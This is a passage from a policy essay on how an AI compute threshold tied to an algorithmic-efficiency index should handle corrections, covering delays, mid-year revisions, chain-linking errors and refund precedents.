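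Waiting for a second reading almost always favours developers, because the threshold is supposed to fall and any delay keeps it high. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed the new threshold whether the index is 4 or 6, but it would not be covered until July because the old threshold of 10²⁶ would remain in force.

Forward correction favours the developer when the index is corrected downward and the public when it is corrected upward. But it can move the threshold mid-year, which would give developers a reason to dispute every value after its release. A minimum size for mid-year corrections would reduce disputes. If only corrections of more than 25% changed the threshold mid-year, a correction like METR's, of up to 20%, would wait for the next regular value.

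The stakes in such disputes are smaller than they look. If algorithms improve 4x a year, the index goes from 4 to 6 in about three and a half months, so the January error meant the right threshold was applied that much too early. Most developers near the threshold would have faced it soon anyway with their next model.

When an error in an index costs people money, a government can repay them later. In 2000 the Bureau of Labor Statistics found a mistake that had made its price index slightly too low. The Social Security increase for 1999 should have been 2.5% instead of 2.4%, and Congress passed a law to pay pensioners the difference. A government could likewise refund a developer's fees, but it couldn't undo the release of a dangerous model that an error had exempted.

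If developers above the threshold only have to report or test, I would therefore let the first figure take effect at once and apply any correction from the date it is made, since wrongly imposing such a duty wastes some of a developer's staff time. If they needed permission to train, a mistake could stop a legitimate project, and waiting for a second reading would be easier to justify. In either case, a correction that lowers the threshold should, like any other cut, apply only to training runs that start after it.

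There is also a technical trap in correcting forward. Statisticians usually introduce a new method by chain-linking, which keeps the old level and applies only the new growth rate:

new index = old index at the switch × (new method's value now ÷ new method's value at the switch)

Britain will chain-link the RPI to a corrected method in 2030, so past overstatement will stay in the index for good. That is reasonable for pensions already paid, but it would preserve the mistake in a compute threshold. If the old index stood at 6, the corrected one at 4, and the corrected one reached 16 a year later, chain-linking would give 6 × 16 ÷ 4, or 24. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP divided by the index would then be 4.2 × 10²⁴ when it should be 6.3 × 10²⁴, and it would stay a third too low every year after that. The keeper should correct the index's level as well as its growth.

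The index's publisher should also keep every value it has published, next to any later corrections. After several years, the size of past corrections would give a more realistic error range than any formula. Random mistakes should raise the index about as often as they lower it, so if nearly every correction goes the same way, the reviewers should ask who supplied the early figures.
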